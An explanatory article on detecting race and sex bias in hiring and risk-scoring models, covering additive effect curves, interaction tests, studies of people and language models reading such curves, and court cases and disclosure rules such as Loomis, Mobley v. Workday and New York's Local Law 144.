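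Suppose an invented screening model scores résumés that differ in three ways: the name is a man's or a woman's, the candidate has a degree or not, and the candidate has 2, 6 or 10 years of experience. There are twelve combinations, and the experimenter submits each equally often. These are the average scores:

| Experience | Man, no degree | Woman, no degree | Man, degree | Woman, degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
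| 2 years | 50 | 44 | 60 | 60 |
| 6 years | 60 | 54 | 70 | 70 |
| 10 years | 64 | 58 | 74 | 74 |

The design is balanced, so the additive model can be fitted using only averages. The constant is the overall mean, 61.5. Men average 63 and women 60, so the bars for the name are at +1.5 and −1.5. The bars for the degree are at +6.5 and −6.5. The experience curve rises from −8 at two years to +2 at six and +6 at ten, so the first four extra years add more than the next four.

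Leaving experience out of the model would not change the bars for the name, because men and women in the experiment have the same mix of experience. It would change them with ordinary applicants if, for example, three-quarters of the men had ten years of experience and the rest two, and the proportions were reversed for women. The gap between the name bars would then be 10 points instead of 3. The COMPAS mimic may have had the same problem. Randomisation also removes concurvity, so no method can shift the effect of the name onto another feature, though a method that stops fitting too early could still miss a small effect.

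The additive model is nevertheless wrong to put every woman 3 points below a man with the same qualifications. In the table, women score 6 points below comparable men when neither has a degree, and the same when both do. The model's 3 is the average of these two gaps, and it depends on the experimenter's decision to give half the candidates a degree. If 90% of real applicants had degrees, the average gap would be 0.6.

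### Effects that do not add up

An interaction of this kind is easy to see in a table of twelve averages but hard to find with more attributes, and many audits look for it in the wrong way. *LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026) examines a common rule under which audits report a combined bias when a group with two characteristics fares worse than either characteristic alone would suggest. The rule can't distinguish an interaction from two separate effects that add. In the invented example, women average 1.5 points below the mean and people without degrees 6.5 below. Adding these effects puts women without degrees 8 points below the mean, which satisfies the rule even without an interaction.

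Their alternative first fits an additive model to all the attributes. For each pair of characteristics, it then measures how far people with both are, on average, from the model's prediction. In the invented example, women without degrees are 1.5 points below the prediction at every level of experience.

To test whether such a distance could be due to chance, the researchers keep each person's predicted score, randomly flip the sign of the difference between the actual and predicted scores, and measure all the distances again, repeating this 2,000 times. The flips preserve the separate effects but cancel any interaction, because an interaction shifts everyone in the group in the same direction. A pair counts as interacting only if its distance, adjusted for group size, exceeds the largest distance in 95% of the sign-flipped datasets.

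Rahul and colleagues used both approaches to test 738 pairs in synthetic data with no interactions, so any pair flagged was an error. The common rule, with its usual significance test, flagged an average of 66.1 pairs per dataset, and the additive method flagged 0.09. When they added interactions of known size, the additive method found 84% of them, while the common rule found 32% even after they corrected its significance test.

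They then had 13 open models answer personality and mental-health questions about 10,000 invented Indian people with randomly combined attributes. The additive method flagged 3.0% of pairs as interacting and the common rule flagged 7.1%, with little overlap. The strongest interactions involved gender identity and sexual orientation. The models were not making hiring decisions, so the 3.0% doesn't indicate how often interactions occur in résumé screening, but the same method can be used there.

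Some combinations, including caste and class, were too rare to test this way, so the researchers wrote four versions of the same person, changing neither label, only the first, only the second, or both. The interaction is the effect of changing both labels minus the sum of the two separate effects. This method revealed an interaction between caste and class, which the main test had missed, in 12 of the 13 models. An employer's auditor could do the same with résumés. In the invented example, at two years of experience, changing a man with a degree to a woman has no effect, removing his degree subtracts 10 points, and doing both subtracts 16, so the interaction is −6.

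Chupilkin's hiring audit shows how easily one can misread such data. It included a regression with a separate effect for each attribute, which is an additive model. The table adds up its effects for being a woman, being black and having a degree, and compares the total with the actual gap between black women with degrees, who scored highest, and white men without degrees, who scored lowest:

| Decision | Woman | Black | Degree | Sum | Actual gap |
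|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan | 0.53 | 0.94 | 1.54 | 3.01 | 2.94 |
| Job | 0.37 | 1.14 | 2.13 | 3.64 | 3.66 |
| Rental | 0.72 | 1.62 | 1.22 | 3.56 | 3.56 |

The close match does not rule out interactions, because the two groups are opposites on all three attributes. In a balanced design, an interaction between any two attributes shifts both groups by the same amount, so it drops out of the gap. Comparing one group with the overall mean is more informative. For the job, the additive model predicts 92.86 for white men without degrees, and they scored 92.71, so the interactions affecting this group total about −0.15 points. Individual interactions could still be larger and offset one another, or differ in direction between the 18 models.

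Some audits suggest interactions between race and sex. According to VoxDev's *AI in hiring*, a summary of a large experiment by An and colleagues (2025), leading models favoured women but put black men at a disadvantage. Wilson and Caliskan say the biases they found are more than the sum of separate race and gender effects. In their data, black women did better than black men in 66.7% of tests and worse in 14.8%, while white men and white women were close to even. This looks like an interaction, but the percentages are counts of significant tests. To establish an interaction, they would need to compare the size of the gap between black men and women with the size of the gap between white men and women.

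Whether an interaction appears also depends on the scale of the outcome. If a name lowers every woman's score by 3 points, the scores are additive, but a cut-off for interviews changes the outcome only for women who would otherwise have been less than 3 points above it. A table of interview rates would then show an interaction with qualifications that isn't in the scores. Rahul and colleagues found that rounding answers to a four- or five-point scale creates interactions, and their method then raised at least one flag in 20% of datasets where they had planted no interactions.

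An additive summary can also miss an interaction with something outside the résumé. Karvonen and Marks found little effect of race until they added the company's details to the prompt. Bars showing the effect of race under the simple prompt would have been nearly level. They would have been accurate for that prompt but would have misled an employer who relied on them for the longer one.

### What the cues and invented applicants leave out

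A name can suggest class, age or foreign origin as well as race. Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge that their design can't separate the effects of these traits and that they did not check whether each model associated the names with the intended groups. Stating race outright avoids the ambiguity, but few résumés do so, and a model may respond differently to the word "black" than to a name.

Karvonen and Marks took the names off résumés and added membership of an alumni network at either a historically black college, such as Howard, or a mostly white one, such as Georgetown. The college alone was enough to produce bias, but the models might have been responding to prestige rather than race. To test this, Karvonen and Marks used a separate dataset to find the pattern in the models' internal activity that distinguished black from white people, and set it to a neutral midpoint for every applicant.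 The gap shrank, which suggests that the models had inferred race from the college. Across their hiring tests, this edit, which resembles averaging race out of an additive model after training, reduced the gaps to below 2.5 percentage points.

Experimenters can vary only the cues they think of. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites a study in which nine open-weight models picked up demographic identity from the prose of résumés that had no identifying details. If men and women describe the same work differently, a test that changes only the name holds that difference constant and can't measure its effect.

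The applicants are also unusually uniform. Vohra and Ravikiran used 12 basic profiles for each type of decision, and Chupilkin used a single strong candidate with eight years of relevant experience and every essential skill. A small bias might matter more for a borderline candidate, or might disappear when the résumés differ in more important ways.

Finally, these audits tested models, not the hiring systems that employers build around them. Companies such as Workday, which faces a lawsuit over its screening software, may add their own prompts, filters and cut-offs. Chupilkin's models gave the job applicants an average score of 94.7 out of 100. A 1.14-point racial gap would probably have almost no effect if an employer interviewed everyone above 80, but it could noticeably change the shortlist if the employer interviewed only the top few of several hundred similar applicants.

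## Studies of people reading effect curves

A bar below zero for the word "women's" is useful only if somebody notices and understands it. Few researchers have tested whether people can do this, and the results are discouraging. Language models are better than people at finding large faults, but most of the evidence for this comes from medicine.

### Data scientists and planted faults

For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about problems they often met at work. They then built six such problems into a test that used 1994 census data and models predicting who earned more than $50,000. Of the eleven data scientists who took the test, six explored an additive model and its curves, and the other five explored a boosted-tree model with SHAP, a tool that divides each prediction into contributions from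 the model's features.

The researchers asked about each problem area directly, and gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion:

| Problem | Participants who noticed |
|---|---|
| Ages of 10% of high earners replaced with the average, 38 | 4 of 11 |
| One type of employer listed under three names | 1 of 11 |
| Education recorded in two overlapping features | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours grouped into arbitrary bands | 3 of 11 |
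| Data from 1994, possibly too old for current use | 10 of 11 |
| Twenty misclassified people, too few to show how to improve the model | 8 of 11 |

Participants found about 2.5 of the six problems on average. They could spot two of the six, the use of data from 1994 and the reliance on only 20 cases, without reading a curve. On the other four, they succeeded only 11 times out of 44.

The replaced ages produced a spike in predicted income at 38. One user of the additive model saw it and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." A SHAP user checked the average ages in the dataset, found the same pattern and was satisfied. That check could not reveal the error, because the error was in the data and the check showed only that the model matched the data. Participants still rated their confidence in understanding the plots at 5.6 out of 7.

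Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. About half saw plots with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. These participants had less confidence in the model, but few voiced suspicion. They rated the model about as ready for use as the others did. Across the whole survey, about two-thirds of participants leaned towards using the model. Those with more experience of machine learning read the plots more accurately and were more reluctant to use it.

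People using the additive model read its plots more accurately and with less mental effort than people using SHAP read theirs. But hardly anyone in either group knew what the scores meant. For the plots of single features, 1.9% explained the score axis accurately and 7.5% explained it partly. Another 43% repeated the axis title, and the rest misunderstood the axis, often mistaking the score for the model's prediction.

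The researchers did not plant a sex or race effect, but two participants' comments suggest how readers might have treated one. One participant judged from the list of top features that "ethnicity or gender bias" had little influence on the model. A low rank for sex can't establish this if a higher-ranked feature, such as marital status, is a proxy for sex. Another participant, who saw the rearranged plots, listed being white among the reasons for a high predicted income and said this made sense. This may accurately describe incomes in 1994, but a lender's reviewer who reasoned the same way would approve effects that the review should catch.

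### Lay judgements of a race effect

*Explaining Models* (Dodge, Liao and colleagues, 2019) studied how readers reacted to a real race effect. The researchers trained a logistic regression on the Broward County data to predict reoffending from race, age, charge, prior convictions and juvenile convictions. Being black added 0.177 to the log-odds of reoffending, close to the 0.16 implied by the prediction losses that Chang and colleagues reported. In a second version, trained on data adjusted to reduce bias, being black subtracted 0.036.

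The researchers recruited 160 American crowdworkers, who each judged six defendants. They saw one version's prediction with one of four explanations, and rated from 1 to 7 how fairly the software had made it:

| Explanation | What the crowdworkers read |
|---|---|
| Influence | Plus and minus signs for the weight of every feature |
| Demographic | How often past defendants in each category had the predicted outcome |
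| Sensitivity | Which changes to this defendant would reverse the prediction |
| Case-based | How often past defendants with identical features had the predicted outcome |

Participants rated the original model as less fair than the adjusted one. They also gave lower fairness ratings when changing the person's race would have reversed the prediction, and this drop was significantly larger with the sensitivity explanation than with the influence explanation. Of the four explanations, the influence explanation is most like a set of effect bars, so bars may be a poor way to show that race determined the prediction in a particular case.

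The size of the effect helps explain this. A difference of 0.177 in log-odds changes a probability by at most 4.4 percentage points, so it can reverse only predictions close to 50%. There were 23 such cases among about 1,000 in the test data. A list of weights doesn't identify them, whereas the sensitivity explanation stated outright that a white defendant with the same record would have had a different prediction.

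A third of the participants considered the use of race fair or were neutral about it, and they did not rate the original model as less fair. The researchers measured these attitudes after the task, so the explanations may have influenced them. The ratings also measure disapproval rather than the ability to detect a fault. One participant saw the weights of the adjusted model and called it fair "because it doesn't discriminate by race, but rather on age and prior convictions". That is a reasonable reading of the model's direct reliance on race, but it ignores indirect reliance through prior convictions.

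### Visible weights and uncorrected errors

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran a much larger set of experiments, reported in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, to test whether seeing how a model works helps people catch its mistakes. Across four experiments, 3,800 crowdworkers estimated apartment prices, nearly all with help from a linear regression, an additive model whose effect curves are straight lines. Some saw the model's weights and others saw only its predictions. In the first three experiments, the model had either two or eight features. Every version gave the same predictions for nearly all the apartments.

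People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing what it would predict, but they did not follow its predictions more closely than people who had the eight-feature model with hidden weights. One test used an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, so it predicted far too high a price. People who could see the weights corrected this error less than people who could not. The researchers found the same result when they repeated the experiment with prices cut to a tenth.

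The researchers suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd apartment. In the fourth experiment, they warned some participants, chosen at random, that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. Among those participants, seeing the weights no longer made a significant difference. It also made no significant difference in the third experiment, where people estimated every price before seeing the model. The evidence that guessing first helps is weaker, because it comes from comparing separate experiments that also differed in other ways.

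The participants were all judging apartments, not looking for faults in the model. The researchers themselves chose the three-bathroom apartment because they could see from the weights that the model overvalued bathrooms. The results are therefore a stronger argument against showing curves to a judge or recruiter during a decision than against having someone inspect the curves beforehand.

### Language models as readers

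A language model can go through thousands of curves, which would help with a résumé model that has more terms than anyone could read. In *LLMs Understand Glass-Box Models, Discover Surprises, and Suggest Repairs*, Lengerich, Bordt and colleagues (2023) converted each curve into a list of intervals with heights and confidence limits. They gave GPT-4 one curve at a time, asked for anything surprising, and had it combine its notes into a ranked list. On the pneumonia data, it pointed out impossible negative values for albumin, a blood protein, and a fall in risk at extremely high heart rates. The older GPT-3.5 was less reliable and described five surprises in a pneumonia model that the researchers had not given it.

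GPT-4 also misread the score axis, as many of the surveyed data scientists had. When the researchers asked for the average risk of an 82-year-old patient, it converted the height of the age curve, 0.29, directly into a 57.2% chance of death. Lengerich and colleagues call this answer correct, but it leaves out the constant. If the rest of the patient's score corresponded to a risk of 10%, adding 0.29 would raise the risk only to about 13%.

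In quick experiments, they also found that language models often focused on whether a curve was above or below zero and neglected its shape. They had seen the same habit in people new to these plots. With bars for sex, a reader with this habit would judge each bar by its height rather than look at the distance between the bars, which is what matters.

Bordt, Lengerich and colleagues (2024), in *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models*, tested GPT-4's basic skills in reading effect curves. It read 64 of 75 values correctly and found the largest jump in 27 of 31 curves. It recognised 11 of 12 curves that only rose or only fell, but wrongly put 9 of 50 others in that category.

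They also ran the clearest test with a planted sex effect. In a model of survival on the *Titanic*, they swapped the values for men and women, so that being male appeared to help. GPT-4 described the swapped bars correctly and called the result counterintuitive. This single check tested whether it would describe the graph or repeat what it already knew. The researchers had pointed it to the sex feature, the effect was very large, and the true history is famous. With a hiring model, there is no such well-known answer to compare with the bars. None of the studies was designed to plant a race effect.

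More recently, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-imodels*, had coding agents redesign models so that a language model could answer questions from the printed text alone. The language model passed 49% of the tests with a standard Explainable Boosting Machine, and between 69% and 78% with two of the best redesigned models. On a mortgage dataset, clearer printouts helped agents report a small effect of gender. Each dataset came with a question, so this doesn't show that an agent would have looked for the effect unprompted. Some of the redesigned models also print a simplified straight line but use a more complicated curve for their predictions, so their printouts are no longer exact.

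The newest test, *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (Liu and Yang, 2026), let GPT-6 Astra submit invented patients to 32 models of stroke outcomes and see the predictions instead of printed curves. Some of the models were additive. The researchers had planted one flaw in each of 24 models: a group whose risk was too low, a reversed risk factor or an arbitrary step. GPT-6 Astra found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs and listed it first in 68 of those.

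It also reported many other problems. The researchers could check 1,089 of these reports, and 60% failed a test they had fixed in advance, mostly because the step was real but small. That 60% includes the 15% of reports that described something the researchers could not find in the model. In 21 of 24 runs on models with no planted flaw, it still listed at least one problem.

The only missed flaw was the smallest reversal, of a risk factor with an average effect of 0.29. The race effect in the model used by Dodge and colleagues was smaller still. Sex was an input to the stroke models but was not among the ten factors the researchers could choose to reverse, and race was not an input. The instructions also named the three kinds of problem to look for. We therefore can't assume that the 96% success rate would hold in a search for modest sex or race effects.

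### An inspection procedure

Nobody in these studies tested a complete procedure for finding discrimination in effect curves, but their results support parts of one:

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| State expectations before looking | Advised; guessing first may have helped in the apartment experiments |
| Show uncertainty and the number of people at each value | Advised |
| Check the sensitive attribute and known proxies first | Advised for discrimination; tested for other known faults |
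| Switch the attribute for people near the cut-off | Tested on lay readers' fairness ratings |
| Compare the groups' total contributions | Advised; the arithmetic is exact |
| Check each suspicious finding on the model and on new data | Tested on the stroke models |

The expectations should be written down and specific, such as the largest acceptable distance between the bars for men and women. Otherwise a reader can find a reason to accept almost any shape, as the user did with the spike at 38. A participant in Kaur and colleagues' study similarly said that it was hard to evaluate what the tool showed without a hypothesis.

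Showing the number of people at each value could have exposed that spike. Suppose a quarter of the people in the census data were high earners, and ages were spread evenly from 20 to 60. Changing the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38 would affect about 2.5% of the dataset, roughly as many people as were already that age, so the bar for 38 in a chart of ages would be about twice as tall as its neighbours. Error bars might not have helped, since they would be narrow at a value shared by so many people.

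A checklist of proxies should list the faults to look for as well as the features to check. Kaur and colleagues' questions directed people to the affected features, but most still missed the faults. The warning in the apartment experiment, by contrast, described exactly what was unusual. For résumés, one item might be whether naming a women's college lowers the score. A program can do much of this checking. Liu and Yang's script looked for their three kinds of flaw and found all 24.

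Even if the inspector finds nothing with the checklist, they should compare the groups' total contributions, then read the curves that contribute most to the gap.

A suspicious shape may be a real feature of the model but poor evidence about people. Liu and Yang tested 601 unexpected relationships that GPT-6 Astra had found in the unflawed models. Only 11% held among patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs. Of those that had first passed a check on the training data, 33% held. A pattern that fails on new data can still cause discrimination, because a hiring model that learned to subtract points for "women's" from a chance pattern in old records still subtracts them from real applicants.

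An employer or court could test its inspectors the way Liu and Yang tested GPT-6 Astra. It could add sex or race effects of known sizes to some copies of a model, mix those with unaltered copies, and count how many of the added effects the inspectors find and how many false alarms they raise. Some of the added effects should be as small as 0.18, about the size of the race effect in Dodge and colleagues' model, and some should be divided among several proxies.

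## Court cases and disclosure rules

Planting faults in copies of a model requires access to the model, which the people scored by these tools rarely have. Two American lawsuits show how much courts will help them. In *Loomis*, a convicted man objected to the use of COMPAS in his sentencing. In *Mobley*, job applicants are suing Workday, which sells recruiting software. Neither case has led to a finding that a tool discriminated by race or sex, or to the publication of a scoring formula.

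### *Loomis* and the secret formula

Prosecutors in Wisconsin said Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to the lesser charges of trying to flee an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The judge ruled out probation, citing the scores, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history, and sentenced him to six years of confinement and five of supervision.

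Loomis argued that using the scores had violated his right to due process. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin ruled against him in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016).

Loomis first objected that the scoring method was secret. Earlier rulings had established that a defendant must be able to see and dispute the information on which a judge bases a sentence. Loomis said he could not dispute a score without knowing how Northpointe weighted the inputs. The court replied that he had the same report as the judge and could check the 21 questions and answers it listed, including one that recorded 12 previous arrests. The court said he could also argue that other facts showed the scores were wrong.

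This protects a defendant only against errors in the inputs. If the report had listed 12 arrests for a man with two, he could have proved the mistake but not how many points it had added to his score. If the inputs were right but the formula scored young people too harshly, he would have had no way to show it. With an effect curve for arrests, he could have calculated the effect of the mistake by subtracting the curve's height at two from its height at 12.

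The justices did not know much more about COMPAS than Loomis did. Relying on Northpointe's guide, they wrote that the scores depend largely on criminal history, but Rudin and colleagues later tried to infer the formula and found a large effect of age. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was "a significant problem". The justices had repeatedly asked at oral argument how it worked and got few answers. The court had refused, over Abrahamson's dissent, to accept a brief from Northpointe.

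The case was easier to decide because the trial judge said afterwards that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS. The court said a score that determined a sentence would raise due process problems, so it did not approve using a secret formula to decide anything by itself.

### *Loomis* and the use of sex

Loomis also objected that COMPAS took his sex into account. Because the formula was secret, the two sides could not agree on how COMPAS used it. Loomis said sex counted as a risk factor. The state said men and women took the same assessment, and the software then ranked each person against others of the same sex.

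Either method relies directly on sex, because changing only the recorded sex could change the score. The court accepted the use of sex for accuracy, reasoning that men reoffend more often than women, so a tool that ignored sex would misclassify both. It also held that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on his sex. The court did not decide whether the practice violates the Equal Protection Clause, because Loomis did not raise that claim.

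The accuracy argument fits Loomis's description of the tool better than the state's. Suppose women generally have lower raw scores than men, and a certain raw score is higher than 65% of men's scores and 85% of women's. If the tool ranks people against their own sex, a man with that raw score gets a 7 and a woman gets a 9. But if women reoffend less than men with similar records, her risk is lower than his. Broward's scores also overstated women's risk, and ranking by sex would be one explanation if the county used it. Comparing Loomis with other men would probably have lowered his scores.

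Someone reading effect curves could miss this kind of direct reliance. In the state's version, the raw score has no bars for sex, so every curve could look neutral. The software would use sex only when converting the total to a score from 1 to 10. An inspector therefore needs the conversion table as well as the graphs.

### The warnings

The court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores but not to use them to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe a sentence should be. A score also can't be the determining factor in whether an offender can live safely under supervision. Judges must give independent reasons for the sentence, and any report to them that contains COMPAS scores must carry these written warnings:

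- Northpointe has used its trade secrets to withhold how it weights the factors and calculates the scores.
- The scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether the scores disproportionately classify minority offenders as higher risk.
- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, nobody had yet validated it for Wisconsin, and it needs constant monitoring as populations change.
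- Northpointe developed it for corrections departments, not for sentencing.

The warning about minority offenders is the only part of the decision that deals with race in the scores, since Loomis had not objected to them on the basis of race. The court cited ProPublica's analysis, published seven weeks earlier, but said it could not judge the reliability of such research. A judge who reads the warning learns that there may be a problem, but not how large it is or what to do about a particular defendant's score of 8. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack added that judges may consider COMPAS but not rely on it. That distinction is hard to enforce because nobody can measure how much a score influenced a judge.

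### *Mobley* and the vendor's liability

Derek Mobley, a black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in February 2023, according to Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), which relays Reuters' reporting. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and that every employer rejected him, sometimes within hours. His résumé lists Morehouse College, a historically black college for men, and the plaintiffs argue that the software could have used it as a proxy for his race. Karvonen and Marks found that listing such a college can change a language model's decisions, but the models they tested favoured the black applicants. The software could therefore have inferred Mobley's race from his college, but this doesn't show that it penalised anyone for their race.

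Workday's main defence is that employers make the hiring decisions. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) recounts Mobley's reply that Workday was an employment agency, an indirect employer or an agent of the employers. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal job discrimination law, filed a brief supporting him. Judge Rita Lin dismissed his first complaint but in July 2024 let an amended one proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. She reasoned that, if the allegations were true, employers had delegated traditional hiring functions, including rejecting applicants, to Workday's tools.

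This ruling matters to anyone who wants to examine a formula. If applicants could sue only employers, they would have to bring a separate case against each one, and an employer may not know how its vendor calculates a score. Lin rejected the claims that Workday intended to discriminate. The remaining claims allege disparate impact, so the plaintiffs don't have to prove that the software uses race or sex directly.

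The next major ruling, *Derek Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, concerned only age. In May 2025, Lin preliminarily certified a collective of applicants aged 40 and over, which let the plaintiffs notify others and invite them to join. At this stage, she considered only whether the allegations were plausible and the applicants' situations similar enough, but did not decide whether the software disadvantaged older people. More than 15,000 people have since joined.

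In June 2026, Lin let applicants pursue claims under California's discrimination law even if they live outside the state. HR Dive reports that Workday had not disputed that it designed, trained and controlled the tools from its California headquarters. Lin also let one plaintiff pursue a disability claim based on proxies, such as patterns of medical leave and recovery. A claim of bias against Asian American applicants failed because the plaintiffs had not followed the correct procedure to add it, according to American Bazaar. In July, Lin refused to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age law, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

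### What is public about Workday's models

The remaining race and sex claims are that the tools disproportionately harm black applicants and women. The sex claim is newer, since Lin's May 2025 order lists only race, age and disability.

Workday told the court that one tool, Candidate Skills Match, extracts skills from the job advertisement and from the application or résumé. It then reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". The company told Fortune (2025) that it does not train its tools to use or identify characteristics such as race, age or disability.

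If Workday's description is accurate, it rules out only direct reliance, since Minot and colleagues found that men and women in the same occupation list different skills. The description omits how much weight each skill gets and which words count as evidence of it.

The plaintiffs also allege that Workday trains its software on employers' existing workforces, which could reproduce past bias. This resembles the ACLU's account of how Amazon trained its tool. Workday disputes the allegation, which in the 2025 order concerned a product called Assessment Connector. Workday's lawyers said the product only links employers to other companies' AI features, but they offered no evidence at the time.

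Workday has tested its tools for bias, but the plaintiffs cannot see the data. In May 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled that attorney-client privilege protects the data because Workday's lawyers had curated it, according to *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* by Maatman, Brown and Underwood. A company that runs its tests through lawyers can thus withhold even outcome statistics from the people they concern.

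To succeed on disparate impact, the plaintiffs must identify a practice and show that it caused a significant disparity. Scores and group membership for enough applicants would establish the disparity. To find its cause, the plaintiffs could break it down by input if they obtained an additive formula, or test the tool with paired résumés if they could use it but not see the formula.

### The fight over class certification

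On 14 September 2026, the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify the case as a class action. Workday opposed the request on 10 November and asked her to break up the age collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises both filings. The proposed classes cover race, sex, age and disability and, according to Workday, would include millions of applicants to hundreds of employers over six years.

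Workday argues that the applicants' experiences differ too much for a single case. The plaintiffs challenge three features. Candidate Skills Match and Spotlight rate how well an application fits a job, and Fetch finds past applicants for recruiters. Workday says that two companies built these features using different training data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored the overwhelming majority of the 15,000 people in the age collective.

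These arguments concern what applicants have in common, and they would have some merit even if one of the features were biased. If only some employers used that feature, many people in the proposed class would have suffered no harm from it. Lin answered in 2025 that the system's effect could be a common question even if employers gave its recommendations different weight, but she must now examine the evidence more closely.

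Workday also says that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained don't include it, and gave no opinion on causation. If this description is fair, the missing ages are a more serious problem for the age claim than the differences between employers. Nobody can calculate a disparity by age without ages or a good substitute, such as graduation dates.

Workday makes a weaker argument when it says that the plaintiffs' declarations describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature and at nearly 500 that had not. Most applications fail whatever software an employer uses. According to the plaintiffs, who cite testimony from a Workday witness, the platform handled more than 356 million applications in 2024 and employers made about 27 million offers, or roughly one for every 13 applications. If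 a biased tool cut someone's chance of an offer from 8% to 6%, nearly all of that person's applications would end in rejection or silence with or without the tool. A useful comparison would measure success rates among all applicants, including those who got jobs.

Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. The hearing will concern whether the applicants can sue together, leaving for later whether the tools disadvantaged black applicants or women.

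### New York's impact ratios

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, allows employers to use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Employers must also post a summary of the results by sex and race, which the *Mobley* court has not required.

The auditor calculates each group's *selection rate*, the share of its applicants whom the tool advances, and divides it by the rate of the group with the highest one. The result is the *impact ratio*. The calculation covers sex, race and combinations of the two. Suppose a tool produces these results:

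| | Applicants | Advanced | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |
| Women | 1,000 | 140 | 14% |

The impact ratio for women is 14/20, or 0.70. Under the *four-fifths rule*, a rule of thumb from 1978 federal guidelines, a ratio below 0.80 is generally evidence of disparate impact. The tool would have had to advance at least 160 women to reach 0.80. The local law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.70 has complied with it, though the figure might help an applicant sue under another law.

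Like the error rates for COMPAS, the ratio does not show which inputs cause a gap. A good ratio can also hide a penalty that would be obvious on a graph. Suppose another tool rejects every résumé containing the word "women's" and advances 20% of the remaining men and 20% of the remaining women. If 100 of the 1,000 women and none of the men use the word, the tool advances 180 of the other 900 women, and the women's selection rate is 18%. The impact ratio is 0.90, above four-fifths, even though the tool has rejected every applicant who mentioned a women's club or college.

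For a tool that gives scores, the auditor instead compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This can hide a gap among the top candidates. Suppose men and women apply in equal numbers, their scores follow bell curves of the same width, and women average a fifth of a standard deviation lower. About 54% of men and 46% of women score above the median, a ratio of 0.85. If the employer interviews only the top 5%, it interviews about 6% of the men and 4% of the women, a ratio of 0.66.

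Enforcement has been weak. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day. But in an audit published in December 2025, the state comptroller's office found at least 17 possible violations among 32 companies, while the city's own review of the same companies had found one. The law also largely leaves employers to decide whether it applies to them, since it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement. An employer that believes its recruiters make the decisions may conclude that it has nothing to publish, and an applicant can't easily tell whether the employer is right.

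### What other rules would reveal

The other rules and cases differ in what they could put before an auditor:

| Rule or case | Outcome statistics | Effect curves |
|---|---|---|
| Connecticut's ban on using AI as a defence | Not required by the ban | Not required by the ban |
| US disparate-impact law | Usually needed to prove a claim | Only if an agency or plaintiff obtains the formula |
| Eightfold lawsuit over applicants' data | Not the aim of the case | Not the aim of the case |
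| EU AI Act's high-risk duties | Part of the required testing | Not required, but regulators could obtain the means to draw them |

Connecticut's SB 5, which took effect on 1 October 2026, bars employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims. Mills calls this the strictest employer-liability provision in any US state. It may encourage employers to ask vendors harder questions before buying a tool, but a liability rule does not itself show how the tool calculates a score.

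In April 2025, however, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. The EEOC, which had supported Mobley in court, has deleted its guidance on AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). The order did not repeal the statutes, and applicants can still sue. But federal investigators can demand records that a rejected applicant never sees, so their withdrawal removes one of the few ways an outsider can obtain a formula.

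A lawsuit against another vendor, Eightfold, seeks to give applicants access to their data. Plaintiffs allege that the company compiles information from online sources such as social media profiles and sells rankings of candidates to employers. They argue that these rankings are consumer reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, so applicants should have a chance to correct mistakes (Bloomberg Government, *Eightfold AI Sued Over 'Hidden' Reports on Job Applicants*, 2026). If the plaintiffs win, applicants could be in a similar position to Loomis, able to check the facts used in a score but not the weight each fact received.

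The EU's AI Act comes closest to letting outsiders inspect the model itself. It classifies tools for screening job applicants as high-risk, along with some police tools for predicting reoffending. Vendors must examine their training data for bias and document the system's logic and main design choices. Vendors of hiring tools normally assess their own compliance, so no independent auditor has to see the model before it goes on sale. However, regulators can demand the documentation and, in some circumstances, the source code. An applicant can ask the employer to explain the tool's role in a decision and the main reasons for that decision.

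These duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027. The Act does not require vendors to use readable models. A regulator who obtained the code and fitted values of an additive model could draw every curve and heat map, while the same access to a large neural network would yield millions of weights that nobody can interpret one by one.
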